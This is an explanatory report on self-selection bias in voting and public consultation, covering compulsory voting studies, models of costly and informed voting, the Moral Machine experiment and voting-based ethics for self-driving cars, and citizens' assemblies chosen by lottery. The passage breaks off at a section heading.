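When none of these is possible, organisers can at least work out how much the result would change if participation depended on the answer itself. *How Non Ignorable is the Selection Bias in Non Probability Samples?* (2018) describes a sensitivity analysis for numerical answers that uses a number φ between 0 and 1. At φ = 0, participation depends only on the recorded characteristics that predict the answer, so ordinary weighting works. At φ = 1, it depends only on the answer. The data contain no information about φ, so the analyst has to try several values.

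Let d be the gap between the sample and the population in the answer that the recorded characteristics predict, and r the correlation between predicted and actual answers in the sample. With d in standard deviations of the prediction, a formula that Andridge and Little published in 2011 gives the raw average's error, in standard deviations of the answer, as

error = d · ( φ + (1 − φ)r ) / ( φr + 1 − φ )

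If d is 0.2, the estimated error depends on φ as follows.

| φ | Strong predictors (r = 0.8) | Weak predictors (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The assumption about φ makes little difference when the predictors are as good as party and past vote, but with weak predictors the possible error runs from almost nothing to a full standard deviation. In the car-park vote, the voters already matched the town on age and sex, and neither predicted the answers at all, so d and r are both zero. At φ = 1 the formula is then zero divided by zero, and the organisers cannot use it to estimate their 16-point error.

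## Compulsory voting in Australia and who turns out

When voting is voluntary, voters are also a self-selected sample of the people entitled to vote. Election officials can't weight the ballots afterwards, as Wang and colleagues did with the Xbox answers, because the law gives every ballot the same value. The only option is to change who votes, which some countries do by fining people who don't.

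Australia's federal parliament made voting compulsory in 1924, after turnout fell below 60 percent. Krasa and Polborn (2009), in *Is mandatory voting better than voluntary voting?*, credit the law with raising turnout above 90 percent, although the fine was only 15 dollars when they wrote and people could avoid it with a written excuse. The Australia Institute's *Compulsory voting* (2020), a briefing in favour of the law, however, reports record low turnout in federal elections and suggests considering fines that rise with income.

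### The case for making everyone vote

The political scientist Arend Lijphart made the best-known argument for compulsory voting in his presidential address to the American Political Science Association. Lijphart (1997) argued in *Unequal Participation* that low turnout is also unequal, because less well-off citizens are the most likely to stay at home. Politicians have more reason to please people who vote, so policy ends up favouring the better-off.

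As with nonresponse in a survey, the gap in turnout matters only if nonvoters want something different from voters. Polling nonvoters is an uncertain way to find out. Lijphart argued that they have often given political questions little thought, so their answers may differ from the votes they would cast if mobilised. Places that changed their voting laws provide better evidence, because former nonvoters there actually voted.

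### The Australian states

The Australian states made voting compulsory in their own elections between 1915 (Queensland) and 1942 (South Australia). Fowler (2013), in *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout*, used the differences in timing to separate the effect of the laws from national changes in opinion. Suppose Labor gained 12 points in a state that had just made voting compulsory, and 4 points over the same years in states where it was still voluntary. The estimated effect of the law would be 8 points. This estimate is right only if, without the law, support for Labor would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states.

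Before voting was compulsory, wealthy Australians voted much more than working-class ones. Fowler found that compulsory voting raised turnout by 24 percentage points, which increased Labor's share of votes and seats by 7 to 10 points. A comparison with other rich countries suggested that compulsory voting also raised national spending on pensions. This evidence seems weaker to me because it rests on a single country, and anything else that set Australia apart in those years could have contributed.

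These figures imply that the new voters supported Labor much more than the existing voters did. If new voters make up a share s of all voters, and their support for Labor is d points higher than other voters', Labor's vote share rises by s × d points. If turnout rose by 24 points to about 90 percent, s is 24/90, or about 27 percent. Labor's support must then have been 26 to 38 points higher among the new voters than among people who would have voted anyway, assuming that the latter didn't change their votes.

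### Austria and Switzerland

Not all studies elsewhere have found such effects. Austria's nine states introduced and repealed compulsory voting at different times for different kinds of election. *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending* (Hoffman, León and Lombardi, 2015) compared the states from 1949 to 2010. Compulsory voting raised turnout from roughly 80 percent to roughly 90 percent, even though the authorities almost never collected the fines. Between 15 and 30 percent of the extra voters cast an invalid ballot.

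Hoffman and colleagues found no clear change in the vote shares of left-wing or right-wing parties, the winner's margin or state spending. Spending may still have changed, since the 95 percent confidence interval for total spending runs from a fall of 0.9 percent to a rise of 7.1 percent. That range rules out an effect on the scale of women's suffrage in the United States, which raised health spending by about a third, according to research they cite.

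Survey answers suggest that the parties' vote shares hardly moved because compulsory voting mostly brought in Austrians with no party preference. It increased turnout among them by 14.8 points, compared with 3 to 4 points among supporters of the main left-wing and right-wing parties.

The results from Switzerland were very different. *Does Compulsory Voting Increase Support for Leftist Policy?* (Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid, 2015) studied the canton of Vaud, where voting in federal referendums was compulsory from 1925 to 1948, apart from a break during the Second World War. The fine was two francs, more than a low-skilled worker earned in an hour, and police went to nonvoters' homes to collect it.

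Bechtel and colleagues compared Vaud with cantons where voting stayed voluntary, using referendums on which the Social Democrats and the pro-business Free Democrats recommended opposite votes. Turnout rose by 33 points, and the Social Democrats' position gained 19 points as a share of valid votes. The 19-point estimate falls to 12 without statistical controls, and to 10 when the researchers classify proposals as left-wing themselves instead of relying on party recommendations. A looser comparison of all Swiss cantons from 1908 to 1970, many of which enforced their laws less strictly, gives a 10-point rise in turnout and a 4-point gain for the left.

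| | Australian states | Austrian states | Vaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Fines | Fines, rarely collected | Fines, collected at the door |
| Rise in turnout | 24 points | About 10 points | 33 points |
| New voters as a share of all voters | About 27% | About 11% | About 40% |
| Gain for the left | 7 to 10 points | None detected | 19 points (10 to 12 by other methods) |

Part of the difference comes from the number of new voters. In Austria they were only about a ninth of the total. Even if their support for the left had been 30 points higher than other voters', the result would have moved by little more than 3 points, which is hard to detect with nine states. In Vaud and Australia far more people had been staying at home, so the results could change more.

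The penalties may also have drawn in different people. Bechtel and colleagues argue that a flat fine puts the most pressure on the poorest people, who in interwar Switzerland had strong reasons to want pensions and unemployment benefits. Austria's law worked mainly as a statement of civic duty. The Swiss also voted on policies one at a time. In an election, parties can change their programmes to suit a new electorate, so a real change in what voters want may not appear in the parties' vote shares.

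Higher turnout doesn't always help the poor. Hoffman and colleagues cite research showing that postal voting in Switzerland raised turnout but reduced welfare spending. Some turnout campaigns have their greatest effect on people who already tend to vote. For example, if turnout rises from 50 to 60 percent among the rich and from 30 to 33 percent among the poor, the ratio of rich to poor turnout grows from 1.67 to 1.82.

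Even Vaud's law created a new skew while removing an old one. The Free Democrats passed it over the Social Democrats' opposition because they wanted French-speaking cantons to have more weight in federal decisions. With about 83 percent of its citizens voting instead of 50 percent, Vaud counted for roughly 1.7 times as much in the national total as it otherwise would have.

### What if voters are the people who care most?

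If people vote only when they care enough about the outcome to take the trouble, turnout carries information about how much they care, which would be lost if everyone voted. The difference between voters and nonvoters, which this report has so far treated as a fault, may then be useful.

Suppose 600 people in a town of 1,000 would each gain 1 unit from option A, and the other 400 would each gain 3 units from option B. If everyone votes, A wins by 600 to 400, even though A would produce a total gain of 600 units and B 1,200. Now suppose turnout is proportional to the stakes, at 10 percent for A's supporters and 30 percent for B's. B then wins by 120 votes to 60. B's supporters are 40 percent of the town but two thirds of the voters, yet this skewed sample chooses the option with the larger total gain.

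By the participation-ratio formula, B wins the vote when its supporters turn out at more than p/(1 − p) times the rate of A's supporters, where p is the share of the population that supports A. B has the larger total gain when its supporters' average stake is more than p/(1 − p) times that of A's supporters. If turnout is proportional to the stakes, B therefore wins exactly when it has the larger total gain.

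*Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2015) shows when people acting on their own would produce this kind of turnout. In the model in a 2012 draft, each person knows how much they would gain if their side won and how great a burden voting would be in time and effort. They vote if the gain, multiplied by the chance that their vote decides the election, is greater than the burden. The burden is unrelated to which side people support or how much they care, and for some people it is close to zero.

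If costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, doubling a group's stakes doubles the share of its members who find voting worthwhile. The expected votes then satisfy

A's votes / B's votes = (A's total gain / B's total gain) × (chance that a vote for A is decisive / chance that a vote for B is decisive)

In the town, the first fraction on the right is 600/1,200, or 0.5. The second is above 1 when A is behind, because an extra vote is more likely to matter to the trailing side. This narrows B's lead but can't reverse it. If A were ahead, the second fraction would be below 1, and multiplying it by 0.5 would put A behind, which is a contradiction. In a very large election, B's share is about 61 percent, less than two thirds.

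Krishna and Morgan extend the result to other distributions of costs. They also show that, among rules requiring a fixed share of the votes, only simple majority has this property. If A needs two thirds of the votes to win, the rule in effect gives the gains of B's supporters four times as much weight as those of A's. In the published version, they give conditions on the distributions of gains, costs and the size of the electorate under which majority rule picks the option with the larger total gain, and show that it can fail to do so when those conditions don't hold.

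### Can too many people vote?

*Costly Voting* (Börgers, 2004) makes an earlier argument against compulsory voting. It assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, so the argument doesn't depend on differences in intensity. It also assumes that everyone is equally likely to favour either option, and that people differ in how burdensome they find voting. Under these assumptions, each vote slightly harms the other voters.

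The smallest case is a club with two members, Ana and Ben, who toss a coin to break ties. If only Ana votes, she gets her way. If Ben votes too, he agrees with her half the time and the coin decides otherwise, so her chance of getting her way falls to 75 percent. If Ana stays at home, her chance is 50 percent whether Ben votes or not. So on average Ben's vote never helps her, and it hurts her if she votes. Ben has no reason to consider this, so turnout is too high even when voting is voluntary, and making it compulsory worsens the problem.

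Krasa and Polborn show how much depends on the assumption that the two camps are evenly matched. When 70 percent of the population favours A over B, many of A's supporters leave the voting to others. B's supporters turn out at a higher rate because there are fewer of them to rely on. A's supporters therefore make up more than 70 percent of the people who stay home, and an extra vote for A benefits most of those people without their having to vote. In a large electorate, encouraging people to vote therefore makes the population better off on the whole, unless the two camps are almost equal in size.

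Krishna and Morgan's model gives a different result, with the better option winning large elections without any encouragement to vote, because it assumes that some people can vote at almost no cost. In Krasa and Polborn's model, everyone's cost of voting is at least some minimum amount. People in a large electorate will then vote only if their vote has a fair chance of being decisive, so very few vote and the outcome approaches a coin toss. The subsidy Krasa and Polborn recommend for a very large electorate equals that minimum cost, so it would let some people vote at almost no cost, as Krishna and Morgan assume. Their argument therefore supports making voting easier, but not necessarily a fine large enough to bring everyone out.

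Neither model describes real turnout well. Suppose a city of a million people has the same stakes as the town above, with voting costs spread evenly between 0 and 3. Krishna and Morgan's formula predicts fewer than 200 votes. B would still almost certainly win, but real elections attract a large share of the electorate, so most voters must have some reason to vote other than the chance of deciding the result. In Austria, fines that hardly anyone had to pay raised turnout by about 10 points, which also suggests that duty matters.

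If enough people vote out of duty, the larger camp can win even when the smaller one cares more. Suppose half of each camp in the town always votes out of duty, and the rest turn out at the same rates as before, 10 percent for A and 30 percent for B. A gets 300 + 30 votes and B gets 200 + 60, so A wins by 330 to 260. At these rates, B wins only if fewer than 23 percent of people vote out of duty.

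### Leaving the decision to people who know more

People may also stay at home because they don't know enough. In *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1996), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explained why an uninformed person might rationally abstain even when voting takes no money or effort. In their model, some voters know which option is better and others don't. An uninformed vote matters only when the election is close to a tie, and then it may cancel the vote of an informed voter.

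Suppose three people want the same outcome, but only one of them knows which of two options will achieve it. If the other two abstain, the group is right every time. If one of them guesses, the group is right 75 percent of the time, because half the time a wrong guess ties the vote and a coin toss decides it. If both guess, the group is also right 75 percent of the time, because they outvote the informed person only when both are wrong.

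Deciding whether to vote is harder in larger groups, because most people know something. *Aggregating Information by Voting* describes the dilemma of a citizen with a tentative opinion, who withholds what she knows if she abstains but may dilute the judgement of better-informed people if she votes. Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Voluntary voting*, find that voluntary voting leads to better decisions than compulsory voting when voters have identical preferences and voting has no cost. When voting has a cost, the correct candidate still wins in the limit as elections become large, and society avoids the cost of bringing everyone to the polls.

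Opponents of compulsory voting often argue that uninterested people will vote at random. *Is Compulsory Voting More Democratic?* correctly argues that this makes the less popular candidate more likely to win, but the effect is tiny in a large election. If 80,000 people split 51 to 49, the leader is ahead by 1,600 votes. Adding 10,000 people who vote by tossing a coin typically changes the lead by about 100. And the votes in Vaud weren't random, since they moved consistently towards the left.

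The stronger objection to relying on informed voters is that people often want different outcomes. A tenant who finds a housing law confusing may leave the decision to people who understand it, but many of them could be landlords. Her abstention helps the group find the right answer only if the same answer is right for everyone. If tenants and landlords have opposed interests, it removes a vote from the tenants' side.

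### When voting costs some people more

The argument from intensity also assumes that voting is no harder for one side than for the other. An hourly worker may lose pay by queuing at a polling station, while a salaried colleague loses nothing. Distance, disability or an unfamiliar language can also make voting harder. Some people with a lot at stake don't vote because they lack the confidence.

We can test this by doubling one group's costs in the town of 1,000. If costs are spread evenly, doubling them halves the share of the group that finds voting worthwhile. In the table, we again assume for simplicity that both camps see the same chance of casting a decisive vote.

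| Gain per person (A, B) | Cost of voting | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner | Larger total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | Equal | 60 | 120 | B | B |
| 1, 3 | Doubled for B's supporters | 60 | 60 | Tie | B |
| 1, 3 | Tripled for B's supporters | 60 | 40 | A | B |
| 1, 1 | Equal | 60 | 40 | A | A |
| 1, 1 | Doubled for A's supporters | 30 | 40 | B | A |

Doubling the burden of voting for B's supporters is enough to eliminate B's lead, even though they still care three times as much. If the burden more than doubles, A wins. The result in the last row is the hardest to defend. A has more supporters and the larger total gain, but B wins because A's supporters find it harder to vote. Krasa and Polborn cite a more general result by Campbell (1999) that in large elections where one side finds it easier to vote, that side almost certainly wins, whichever side the majority prefers.

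Governments have sometimes created such differences in turnout. Bechtel and colleagues note that poll taxes reduced turnout among the poor, and literacy tests reduced it among people with little education. In Brazil, electronic voting in effect gave illiterate people the vote, and Hoffman and colleagues cite an estimate that health spending then rose by about a third. Those people already cared about health care but had found it hard to vote under the old system.

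Low turnout in a group may mean that its members care less about the result or that voting is harder for them, and turnout figures alone don't show which. If 30 percent of one group votes and 10 percent of another, the first group may care three times as much, or both may care equally while voting is three times as hard for the second. A defender of voluntary voting has to show that voting is about equally hard for all groups. Otherwise there is a case for making voting easier, requiring everyone to vote, or choosing decision-makers by lottery.

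The evidence on compulsory voting partly supports the intensity argument. In Austria, most of the people who voted only when the law required it had no party preference, as the argument predicts. In Vaud, compulsion raised turnout by 41 points in referendums on peripheral issues, but by only 26 on issues central to the left, such as pensions and labour rights. More people evidently voted voluntarily when those issues were at stake, though Bechtel and colleagues attribute this to the parties' campaigns. But compulsory voting moved the result on the central issues 11 points to the left. Many of the people who had stayed at home wanted the policies on the ballot, so the voluntary vote had understated support for them.

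## The Moral Machine and its self-selected voters

On the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016, visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail and somebody has to die. By December 2017, 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million decisions. Unlike a compulsory election, the site has no register of everyone entitled to vote and no penalty for staying away, so its voters are whoever hears about it and feels like taking part.

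Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reported the results in *The Moral Machine Experiment* as evidence of what the public expects from self-driving cars. An overlapping group of researchers used part of the data to build a system that decides what the car should do by simulating a vote. Both uses depend on how well the website's visitors represent a larger population.

### Thirteen dilemmas

In each dilemma, the car kills one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. The site draws the groups from 20 characters, including a pregnant woman, a male executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

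A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test six factors, with two dilemmas for each: men versus women, younger versus older people, fit versus overweight people, higher versus lower social status, humans versus pets, and larger versus smaller groups. The remaining dilemma is entirely random. The other three of the nine factors vary throughout: whether sparing a group requires the car to swerve, whether its members are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Afterwards visitors could fill in a survey about their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion, and 492,921 people did.

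To measure each preference, Awad and colleagues used the average marginal component effect. For age, this is

effect = P(a group is spared if it is the younger one) − P(a group is spared if it is the older one)

averaged over all combinations of the other factors. The effect for age was 0.49. One of the two groups always survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and visitors spared the younger group about 74.5 percent of the time. The preference for staying on course was much weaker, at 0.06, which means a split of 53 to 47. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

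The standard error for age was 0.0008, so small that the published chart leaves out the error bars. Standard error measures only random error, not skew in the sample. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray raised a different objection, that the site never let visitors choose to have the car treat everyone equally.

### Who the visitors were

The researchers describe the sample as self-selected in Nature Research's *Reporting Summary* (2018), a form published with the study. Of those who answered the survey, 70 percent were men and 28 percent were women. Most had been to college, and most were in their 20s or 30s. Only about one visitor in five completed the survey, so the make-up of the rest is unknown.

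Awad and colleagues accept that the sample doesn't match the population of each country, and they warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word. They argue that the sample resembles the internet users who are interested in driverless cars and likely to adopt them early. This changes the target population from the public to future customers. Future customers are a reasonable target for a carmaker, but the cars will also share the road with pedestrians who never buy one. Many of those pedestrians are old, and the strong preference for sparing the young comes from a sample with few old people.

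### Agreement among different kinds of visitor

Part of the researchers' defence is that different kinds of visitor largely agreed. They compared two contrasting groups for each of the six personal characteristics in the survey, such as men and women, or the oldest and youngest quarters of the sample. Both groups leaned the same way on all nine factors. A regression that included all six characteristics found no difference as large as ten percentage points. Men were six points less likely than women to spare female characters, and visitors who were one standard deviation more religious were nine points more likely to spare humans over pets.

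On these figures, the surplus of men makes little difference. If women made up half the sample, visitors as a whole would be only about 1.3 points more likely to spare female characters.

The comparison of age groups is less reassuring. Most of the sample were in their 20s and 30s, so the oldest quarter probably includes many people who are nowhere near retirement and isn't a good guide to what pensioners think. Everyone in these comparisons had also chosen to visit the site, so even if the men and women agree with each other, both may differ from people who don't enjoy dilemmas about self-driving cars.

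Visitors to the site chose whether to answer the survey, so the respondents had selected themselves a second time. Awad and colleagues compared the preferences in respondents' sessions with those in the full data and found the same directions and similar sizes. That is good evidence that this second selection had little effect on the results. The comparison can't test whether visitors' preferences differed from the public's, because people who never came to the site left no answers to compare.

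People who agree on the direction of a preference can also differ in its strength, and many dilemmas depend on that strength. Suppose a car can spare either one child or two older people. A visitor who thinks a child's life counts for 1.5 older people's lives will save the two older people, and a visitor who thinks it counts for 3 will save the child. They disagree even though both prefer the young to the old and more lives to fewer. A sample with too many visitors of one kind can therefore misrepresent what the population would choose here, even if everyone in the population shares those two preferences.

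In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed that self-driving cars should not distinguish between people by age. Awad and colleagues predict that policymakers who refuse to favour children will face a strong backlash when such a car kills some. The strength of that backlash would depend on how strongly the public prefers to spare the young, and the visitors' average of 0.49 may overstate or understate that preference.

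### Agreement with other facts about countries

The researchers also compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents. They measured how far each country's preferences were from those of the United States, and compared this with cultural distance based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The rank correlation across 72 countries was 0.49, where 1 would mean that both measures put the countries in the same order. Visitors from more individualistic countries more strongly preferred to save the larger group (correlation 0.5), and visitors from countries with stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare people who crossed illegally (correlation 0.3).

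Random clicking would not produce these patterns, so the site evidently measured something real. But these correlations wouldn't reveal an error that all countries share. If visitors everywhere favoured the young by 10 points more than their compatriots did, every country would keep its rank and the correlations would stay the same. The Facebook vaccination survey was likewise more accurate for comparisons than for absolute levels.

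Skewed samples could create some of the correlations. In more unequal countries, visitors more strongly preferred to spare people of high status (a correlation of 0.41). Awad and colleagues suggest that attitudes to inequality may explain this. In their supplement, they also suggest that wealthy people are over-represented among visitors, especially in unequal countries, in which case at least part of the pattern reflects who visited the site.

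### Reweighting the American visitors

The most direct test of the sample was post-stratification, which Awad and colleagues did only for Americans who had completed the survey. They divided these respondents into 300 cells by age, sex, income and education, and took the population of each cell from a census survey of 15 million people. The site had respondents in 280 cells. The researchers left out the other 20, which held less than 4 percent of the American population.

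Weighting made little difference. The five strongest preferences kept their order and changed only slightly in size. The one clear exception was the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, the second weakest of the nine.

This is useful evidence that the surplus of young men did not create the main American results, but weaker evidence about other differences between visitors and non-visitors. The census survey had no data on religion or politics, so the weights did not adjust for religiosity, which had one of the largest effects in the researchers' own regression. In the Xbox poll, weighting by demographics was not enough without also weighting by party and past vote. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes visitors resemble non-visitors in the same demographic group, and that they would have to repeat the analysis for the other 129 countries.

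### Turning the answers into a voting system

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for a car to settle a dilemma that nobody has voted on. The method uses 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors to predict how each visitor would vote, then combines the predictions.

They describe each outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many elderly men it involves and whether they are crossing legally. Call this list x. Each voter i has a matching list of weights, βᵢ, and the voter's score for the outcome, βᵢ · x, is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. The chance that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

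P(x preferred to z) = Φ( βᵢ · (x − z) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of 1 gives 84 percent. For each voter, the researchers chose the weights that made that person's actual answers most likely.

A car has no time to consult 1.3 million models in an emergency, so they averaged the weights in advance:

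β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

In a dilemma, the car scores each outcome as β̄ · x, where β̄ is the average of the individual voters' model weights and x lists the outcome's features. It picks the outcome with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues compared this shortcut with a Borda count based on the individual models in 3,000 simulated dilemmas. The two methods chose the same outcome 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten, so averaging rarely changed the choice.

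The individual models may not be very good, because each has 23 weights and each visitor answered only about 14 questions. In a simpler simulation with 10 weights and 20 voters, 30 answers per voter were enough to find the right winner 84 percent of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 may be too few. They also worry that visitors were poorly informed or answered carelessly, but expect much of this noise to cancel out in the average. Averaging could plausibly cancel out careless mistakes, but not a skew in who the visitors were, which they don't include in their list of limitations.

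Some of the same researchers worked on a system for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that distributes donated food. The organisers decided whose views should count before they collected any, and the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many of them answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy.

### One visitor, one share

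The average gives every visitor an equal share, so it gives every country a share in proportion to its traffic. If n_c visitors come from country c, and their average weights are β̄_c, then

β̄ = Σ (n_c / N) · β̄_c

The most heavily represented countries included the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France. The larger study had between 101 and 448,125 respondents per country.

In an invented example, the car must again choose between one child and two older people, and the visitors come from two countries. The smaller country has 100 million people and 800,000 visitors, who think on average that a child's life counts as much as 2.6 older people's lives. The larger country has 300 million people but only 200,000 visitors, whose average is 1.6. Visitors from both countries give an older person the same weight.

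| Countries weighted by | Smaller country's share | Larger country's share | A child counts for | The car spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 80% | 20% | 2.4 | The child |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% | 2.1 | The child |
| Population | 25% | 75% | 1.85 | The two older people |

The real countries differed on this question. Awad and colleagues grouped them by their preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some former French territories. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern. The Southern cluster also had a much weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

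China and India, which have more than a third of the world's people, are both in the Eastern cluster. Weighting countries by population would therefore probably shrink the overall preference for the young. Awad and colleagues considered doing this, and also considered weighting all countries equally, which would make Luxembourg count as much as India. They found each option defensible but open to criticism, and kept each country's actual share of the visitors.

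For population weights to work, visitors from each country would also have to resemble the people there who didn't visit. The site was available in ten languages, but not in Hindi. Indians who didn't read English could still follow the pictures, but they were less likely to visit. Giving India more than a sixth of the total weight would multiply the influence of the Indians who did visit, along with any skew among them.

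Even with an equal share each, visitors don't have quite equal influence. Under the formula for P, more consistent answers lead to larger weights, so a visitor who always saves the child pulls the average further than one who usually does.

### What the theorem guarantees

Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, as they did in the swimming-pool election. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this can't happen in their system. Their theorem covers every rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never makes a winning option lose because some voters moved it up their rankings. Plurality, Borda and maximin all qualify. If you apply any of these rules to the summary model, the option with the highest score wins or ties for first place.

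This is because the summary model describes the population as one average voter whose scores vary at random. If option x has a higher average score than option z, any ranking with x above z is at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped, so no reasonable rule could rank z above x. The town with the swimming pool could not fit this model. Plurality and Borda disagreed there because the town had camps with opposed rankings, and averaging removes those camps before the vote takes place.

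The theorem settles which aggregation rule to use, and it holds for any set of average weights, whether they come from all of humanity or from a thousand car enthusiasts. If the Moral Machine's visitors are skewed enough to rank the wrong option first, all the rules will select it.

### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, ask how a minority fares when a system averages preferences in this way. They imagine a population of two groups, each with identical members, and treat a group's weights as an arrow of fixed length, since only the arrow's direction determines which of two outcomes the group prefers. If the two arrows are φ degrees apart and the dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, the groups disagree on a fraction φ/180 of the dilemmas.

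The average arrow lies between the two, closer to the majority's. Let α be the minority's share of the voters and δ the angle between the average and the majority's arrow. Then

tan δ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

and the minority gets its way in δ/φ of the disputed dilemmas.

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 10% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
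| 60° | 33% | 28% | 9% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 7% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 5% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 2% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and it falls further behind as the groups' values diverge. If everyone answers honestly, averaging still treats the minority better than a majority vote on each dilemma, which would give it nothing.

Skewed participation makes the loss worse. If a group is 30 percent of the population but votes at a quarter of everyone else's rate, it makes up just under 10 percent of voters. At an angle of 90 degrees, it then wins about 7 percent of disputes instead of 26 percent.

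If people answer strategically, the minority can lose even this. Feffer and colleagues show that whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average exactly matches its own true preferences. With a 30 percent minority, the majority never has to shift its reported arrow by more than about 25 degrees. In any stable outcome, where neither group could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. With a 30 percent minority, a stable outcome exists if the groups' true preferences are less than about 155 degrees apart. Beyond that, each group keeps finding reasons to change its report.

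Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate their preferences, since their answers would not determine how any car behaved. People would have more reason to exaggerate in a vote that carmakers had promised to follow. According to Feffer and colleagues, the groups would not need to coordinate, as long as individuals knew the groups' relative sizes and the average.

The same paper considers two replacements for averaging. The first is to take the median of each weight, which removes the incentive to exaggerate in the two-group model, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The second is to pick one participant by lottery and follow that person's preferences. Nobody would gain by lying, and a 30 percent minority would prevail 30 percent of the time on average. Critics object that a lottery leaves too much to chance, particularly in life-and-death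 decisions. A lottery among visitors would also reproduce their skew, since countries with more visitors would be more likely to supply the winner.

### Changing who counts

So far the visitors' skew has been an accident of who heard about the site, but someone could also produce it on purpose. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, surveys how people could do this to a machine that follows society's combined values. He groups the methods by whether they affect the system's design or its later use, and by whether they involve standing, measurement or aggregation, a distinction he drew earlier.

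| | In the design | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | – |

The murderous entry is included because a rule such as "follow the values of everyone now alive" doesn't prohibit murder. If one faction killed everyone who disagreed with it, a machine following that rule would count society as unanimous. Baum argues that such a machine might even give people an incentive to kill. He cites the genocide of Indigenous peoples as a case where violence has already reduced the weight of a group's values in any count of the living.

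An open website has a milder version of this problem, because a campaign can send its supporters there. In the two-country example, the million visitors valued a child at 2.4 older people on average. A campaign that recruited slightly more than 400,000 people who valued the two equally would pull the average below 2, and the car would spare the two older people instead. If the organisers had invited people at random from a population register, the campaign's recruits could not have added themselves to the sample.

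Baum uses "manipulation" broadly, for any action that changes society's combined values in a direction the actor prefers. He doesn't think all of it is wrong, since teaching ethics also changes people's values. He concludes that designers need a standard for telling acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, and that they can't derive it from society's combined values, because manipulation alters those values. A Hindi version of the Moral Machine, for instance, would have changed the mix of voters and perhaps the result. That change would count as a correction or a distortion depending on which population the vote was supposed to represent.

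## Climate Assembly UK and selection by lottery

Anyone could vote on the Moral Machine, so its organisers could only correct for skew afterwards. Organisers who choose the voters can reduce it before the vote. One way is sortition, choosing a decision-making panel by lottery, usually with quotas that limit how many members come from each group.

*A More Perfect Algorithm* (Procaccia, 2022) recounts that Athenians filled most public offices by lot in the fifth century BC. They chose jurors with a stone slab that had a column of slots for each of ten tribes. The slab accepted or rejected volunteers a row at a time, so every jury had equal numbers from each tribe. Modern panels chosen by lot, usually called citizens' assemblies, hear evidence and discuss it before they vote on recommendations.

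### From 30,000 letters to 108 members

In June 2019 six committees of the House of Commons announced Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly on how the country should cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050. From 6 November, the organisers sent invitations to 30,000 addresses. They drew 80 percent of these at random from all household addresses and the other 20 percent from the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. Any permanent resident of these addresses aged 16 or over could volunteer.

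The assembly's report counts 1,748 positive replies, or 5.8 percent of the letters. Procaccia gives the pool as 1,727 volunteers. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) puts the participation rate at about 2.9 percent of the people invited, since an average household had two eligible people.

The Sortition Foundation, a British nonprofit, then used a computer to select 110 members, balancing them on age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, urban or rural residence, and concern about climate change. The figures for concern among the population came from a July 2019 Ipsos MORI poll. Of the members selected, 108 attended. They met over six weekends between January and May 2020 and received £150 per weekend, plus expenses.

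| | UK population | Volunteers | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level of education | 27% | 63% | 30% |
| Very concerned about climate change | 52% | 67% | 49% |
| Not at all concerned | 5% | 0.2% | 3% |

People with a degree or another qualification beyond school joined the pool at about 4.6 times the rate of everyone else. People who were very concerned about climate change joined at about 1.9 times the rate of others.

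A plain lottery among the volunteers would have carried both skews into the panel. People with the highest level of education would have had about 69 of the 110 seats, instead of the 30 that matched their share of the population. In 95 percent of such lotteries, they would have had between 60 and 79 seats. Very concerned people would have had about 74 seats instead of 57.

The extra letters to deprived areas probably did little to reduce the educational imbalance among volunteers. In *Diversity, inclusion and intersectionality*, Gill and Lord examined a 2021 assembly on democracy that the Sortition Foundation recruited with the same 80/20 split. Its 344 volunteers came from rich and poor areas in almost the right proportions, but over half of those from the more deprived areas had the highest level of education.

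### What quotas cost

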